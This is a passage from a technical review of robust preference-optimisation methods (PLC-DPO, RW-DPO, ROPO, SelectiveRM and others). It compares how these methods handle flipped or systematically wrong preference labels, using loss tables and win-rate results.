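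The three weights mix the plain loss, the loss with the labels swapped, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO, and pairs with no clear verdict still get mostly the plain loss.

Subtracting the average margin can produce a negative $z$, which is evidence for a reversal, even when the policy agrees with the label. For example, if the average margin and the standard deviation are both 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a $z$ of −0.5. This may be one reason why the average weight on "reversed" was 0.27 when the researchers had flipped only 5 per cent of labels. Errors already in the data may be another.

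Over 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 60.5 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent for the next-best method. On two collections with comparatively clean labels, its win rates were 50.0 and 50.9 per cent, rising to 72.3 and 69.5 per cent when the researchers flipped 30 per cent of the labels.

### Reliability weights in RW-DPO

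RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the policy's probability that the labelled winner is better, the method models the recorded label as having probability

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p).$$

So $1-w$ plays the same role as $\varepsilon$ in FA-DPO, but each pair gets its own value without a regression on features. The table shows the effect of three weights when the policy contradicts the label with a margin of −2, which makes $p$ 0.12.

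| Weight | Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 2.13 | Pushes it towards the label with strength 0.88 |
| ½ | 0.50 | 0.69 | None |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | Pushes it away from the label with strength 0.12 |

Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit, with every weight set to 1. The method then alternates between updating the weights and training the policy. A pair keeps its full weight if the policy agrees with the label, and a penalty on lower weights discourages reducing the weight when the policy contradicts the label only mildly. The penalty stops growing once a weight is very low, so a full reversal has a finite penalty and the weights of strongly contradicted pairs can reach 0.

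In the language-model experiments, all flagged pairs kept weights above one half, so the method reduced their influence but never reversed them. The settings lowered a weight only when the policy contradicted the label by more than 0.85 standard deviations. Under the published update formula, if the policy contradicts a label by two standard deviations, the pair's weight falls to 0.66 on the first pass and settles near 0.64 if its margin stays the same. The reduction in influence can still be large. At a margin of −2, a weight of 0.64 lowers the strength of the push towards the label from 0.88 to 0.07.

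Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with up to 30 per cent of labels flipped at random. They gave conservative and robust DPO the true flip rate. They used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, to judge the policies' answers to 2,000 prompts. The table gives percentage win rates against DPO trained on unflipped labels, averaged over three runs. A win rate of 50 means the two were judged equally good.

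| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | – | – | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

Knowing the flip rate recovered only part of the lost performance, and smoothing did worse than plain DPO. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on clean labels at every flip rate. The rise in RW-DPO's score from 53.4 to 55.1 is within the variation between runs, so it isn't evidence that flips help.

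Correcting flipped labels can't be the whole explanation, because both methods also won when no labels had been flipped. RW-DPO caught only about 30 per cent of the flips, and it also flagged 11 to 13 per cent of the clean labels. At a flip rate of 30 per cent, about a quarter of the pairs left at full weight were therefore still reversed, and plain DPO does badly with that many errors. Lowering the weight of strongly contradicted pairs removes some of the largest updates, which may also keep the policy from overfitting. Errors already in UltraFeedback could also account for some of the gain.

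The two papers differ on how well PLC-DPO identifies flipped pairs. Luo and colleagues recomputed its weights on the final policy and found that flipped pairs received no more than their proportional share of the correction. *PLC-DPO* reports figures accumulated over training: with 20 per cent of labels flipped, the average weight on "reversed" was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. By the end of training, a policy may have learned some flipped labels and stopped contradicting them, which would explain the difference.

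### Leaving out inconsistent samples

Another approach is to exclude suspect pairs. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training a policy and setting aside a fixed share of the pairs, those with the highest losses. It assumes that labels are flipped at random, and shows why the plain DPO loss is unreliable for identifying the flipped ones. If 30 per cent of labels are flipped and clean labels favour the better output 60 per cent of the time, the loss is certain to be higher for a wrong label than for a right one only when the policy's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values, but the filtering takes place before training has finished. ROPO therefore adds a term to the loss that reduces the weight of pairs whose labels the policy strongly contradicts and makes wrong labels easier to separate from right ones.

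Removing a fixed share of pairs, as ROPO does, hurts performance when few labels are wrong. In the tests in *PLC-DPO*, ROPO won 69 per cent of comparisons against plain DPO when 30 per cent of the labels in one collection were flipped, but only 26 per cent on the same collection without added flips.

SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues' method, trains reward models on single responses with a score or a good/bad label, not on pairs. It compares each label with the model's predictions for similar texts. The mismatch between a label and a prediction is the distance between the two texts' vectors plus the loss between the label and the prediction. A solver finds the matching with the smallest total mismatch and may leave a set share of labels unmatched. A label that differs from the predictions for all similar texts has a large mismatch with every prediction, so it tends to stay out of training.

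Pan and colleagues flipped training labels in three datasets and left the test labels unchanged. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted rewards, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

The method clearly improves on ordinary training but only slightly on the best competitor. Most of the gain came from leaving samples out, since a version that did not use text similarity reached 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062. Policies trained with the resulting reward models also scored somewhat higher on three safety tests. On one of these, HarmBench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

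SelectiveRM still needs an estimate of the noise rate, because it works best when the share of labels it keeps is close to 1 minus that rate. It also learns from single responses, so its results don't transfer directly to preference pairs.

### When the errors are systematic

In the earlier case, the better document is a table in 10 per cent of pairs, and the proxy reverses the label on all of them. Clean labels favour the better document 90 per cent of the time, so the true margin is 2.20 for every pair. A builder who checks a random sample finds an average flip rate of 10 per cent and uses it in the loss. With enough data and a flexible model, the fitted margins in favour of the better document are as follows.

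| Loss | Table pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −2.20 | 2.20 |
| Smoothed, $e = 0.1$ | −1.52 | 1.52 |
| Debiased, $e = 0.1$ | Falls without limit | Rises without limit |

Smoothing weakens the wrong preference without correcting it, and the debiased loss strengthens it. Recorded labels favour the table 10 per cent of the time, and the debiased loss treats all of those labels as random flips, so the corrected estimate is that tables never win. The measured flip rate is correct as an average over all pairs, but it is wrong for both groups of pairs.

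A flip probability for each kind of pair could fix this, but the labels alone can't determine it. If tables win 10 per cent of their comparisons, they may be worse and the labels clean, or they may be better and the labels always reversed. Both explanations fit the recorded labels equally well. The theory in *When Human Preferences Flip* therefore has to assume either accurate flip probabilities or an accurate policy. One theorem shows that training recovers the clean-data result if the flip probabilities are accurate, and another shows that the estimates of those probabilities converge if the policy is accurate.

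Methods that rely on the policy's margin usually judge labels by the model's first fit, so they miss the same kind of errors as confident learning. If the model has learned at that stage that tables are bad, RW-DPO leaves the reversed labels at full weight. PLC-DPO treats the few pairs in which a table rightly won as likely reversals, and SelectiveRM would probably exclude those pairs. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when noise resembles a consistent pattern, and *PLC-DPO* lists errors shared by the policy and the reference policy as a limitation.

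Luo and colleagues' guarantees require the first fit to point in approximately the right direction. They describe a case in which a minority of feature-dependent flips turns the first fit towards a wrong direction, and RW-DPO keeps that direction. In their simulations, the corrections help little. The table gives the average angle in radians between the learned and true preference directions, with 10 to 40 per cent of labels flipped.

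| Method | Random flips | Flips that depend on a feature |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on correct labels | 0.150 | 0.153 |
| DPO | 0.383 | 0.591 |
| Robust DPO | 0.383 | 0.592 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.377 | 0.577 |
| RW-DPO | 0.378 | 0.566 |

With feature-dependent flips, RW-DPO closed only about 6 per cent of the gap between plain DPO and training on correct labels, even though all the methods had clean validation data for tuning. The corrections improved the size of the margins more than their direction. Under random flips, RW-DPO reduced the overall relative error from 0.632 to 0.381.

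Running plain DPO for longer before the corrections begin doesn't solve the problem, because the model can learn the bias during this warm-up. *PLC-DPO* extended the warm-up from 7 to 30 per cent of training, and the method's ability to rank flipped pairs above the rest barely changed. That test again used injected flips, not a bias the model had learned during the warm-up.

Information from outside the labels may help more. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to match a reward model instead of fitting the preference labels directly. A pessimistic version adds a further penalty to keep the policy cautious. Both performed about as well as DPO when the preference data were unbiased, and the pessimistic version in particular did significantly better when the data were biased. For a retrieval proxy, the benefit would depend heavily on where the reward model came from, since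 one trained on the same reversed labels could pass on the same error.

### Tests on errors that occur naturally

Most of the results above come from experiments in which researchers flipped labels on purpose. A few tests use the errors already in a dataset, but none of them can be used to measure how many errors there are.

When trained on the full UltraFeedback data with no injected flips, FA-DPO ordered 73.1 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 68.2 per cent for DPO. Its win rate was no better, at 66.9 per cent against 67.0 for DPO. The test labels came from the same source as the training labels, so a model that had learned a bias common to both would have higher accuracy.

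*PLC-DPO* has the widest set of such tests. Trained on HH-RLHF, an older dataset with many doubtful human labels, it won 56.5 per cent of comparisons with DPO, while the next-best method won 53.1. In another test, the Skywork reward model disagreed with 22.9 per cent of 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback labels. If one pair is drawn from the disputed ones and one from the rest, PLC-DPO gives the disputed pair a higher weight on "reversed" about 78 per cent of the time. This supports the claim that it can find some natural errors. However, Skywork also judged most of the comparisons behind the paper's win rates, and two models can share a bias. In a smaller check of the win rates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred PLC-DPO to DPO in 57 per cent of 200 comparisons and 61 per cent of 80.

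The paper also used 10,461 comparisons with several human labels each. The average weight on "tie" was 0.081 where people were unanimous, 0.090 where they were divided and 0.100 where most chose a tie. These averages are in the expected order, but the differences are small, and the test covers ambiguous pairs rather than pairs with reversed labels.

Pan and colleagues treated the original labels in their three datasets as nearly clean because Cleanlab had flagged few of them. Skywork's rate of disagreement on UltraFeedback was much higher. That rate was measured on pairs rather than single responses, but it is still a reason not to take the original labels as the truth.

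None of these tests used pairs from a retrieval proxy with expert labels for the same pairs. Expert labels would show whether a document type loses because it is worse or because the proxy scores it too low, which the recorded labels cannot show. A small sample can be enough to establish that most labels for a document type are wrong. If experts check 30 randomly chosen table pairs and find 27 reversed, the 95 per cent interval for the flip rate on such pairs is about 74 to 97 per cent.

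The builder could then relabel the table pairs, drop them, or set their flip probability in FA-DPO's loss to the measured rate instead of estimating it from the policy. The checks have to cover pairs whose labels match the policy's ranking as well as pairs whose labels don't, because label errors that the policy has already learned will match its ranking.
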